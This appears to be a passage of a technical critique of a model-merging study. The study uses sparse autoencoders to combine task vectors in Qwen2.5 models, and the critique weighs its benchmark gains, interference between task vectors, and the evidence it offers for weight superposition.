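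A related theorem shows that merging methods that split task vectors into perpendicular components cannot remove the overlap between two capability directions without distorting at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to split the task vectors into a larger number of features. They averaged the features the tasks shared, added the others together and converted the result back into weights. To save computation, they did this for only 16 of 197 layers and added the task vectors directly in the rest.

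With three tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method averaged 68.5, compared with 67.7 for adding the task vectors everywhere. The gap was much larger with four tasks and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the method averaged 36.5, adding the vectors everywhere averaged 15.5, and the best of the other methods averaged 33.7. But four of the seven scores in that average are for general knowledge. If each of the four tasks counts equally, the method scores 41.2 and the best alternative, TIES-Merge, scores 40.1. TIES-Merge trims small weight changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones.

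Task vectors can interfere with one another. When the researchers used simple addition to give the smaller model a fourth task vector, for safety, its mathematics score fell from 53 to 34 and its programming score from 15 to 0. One possible reason is that the vectors overlap. Another is that each added vector moves the weights further from the base model, which can do damage even without overlap.

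The gains from sparse autoencoders are also weak evidence for weight superposition. In a direct comparison, sparse autoencoders scored an average of 31.6 and random projections scored 31.0. This gap of 0.6 could be chance, because the average varied across repeated runs of the method with a standard deviation of up to 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks had a smaller share of their active features in common after the split. The Jaccard index, which is the number of active features two tasks share divided by the number that either uses, fell from 0.20 to 0.05. However, the method allows only 8.3% of features to be active at a time, and two unrelated sets of that size would have an index of about 0.04. Most of the fall could therefore come from this limit.

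The paper doesn't report the weight decay used for fine-tuning, so these results cannot show whether decay increases or reduces the overlap. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning copies of the same base model with different strengths of decay. They would have to account for weight decay shrinking the base model's weights in every copy, which adds a common component to all the task vectors even if the tasks share nothing.
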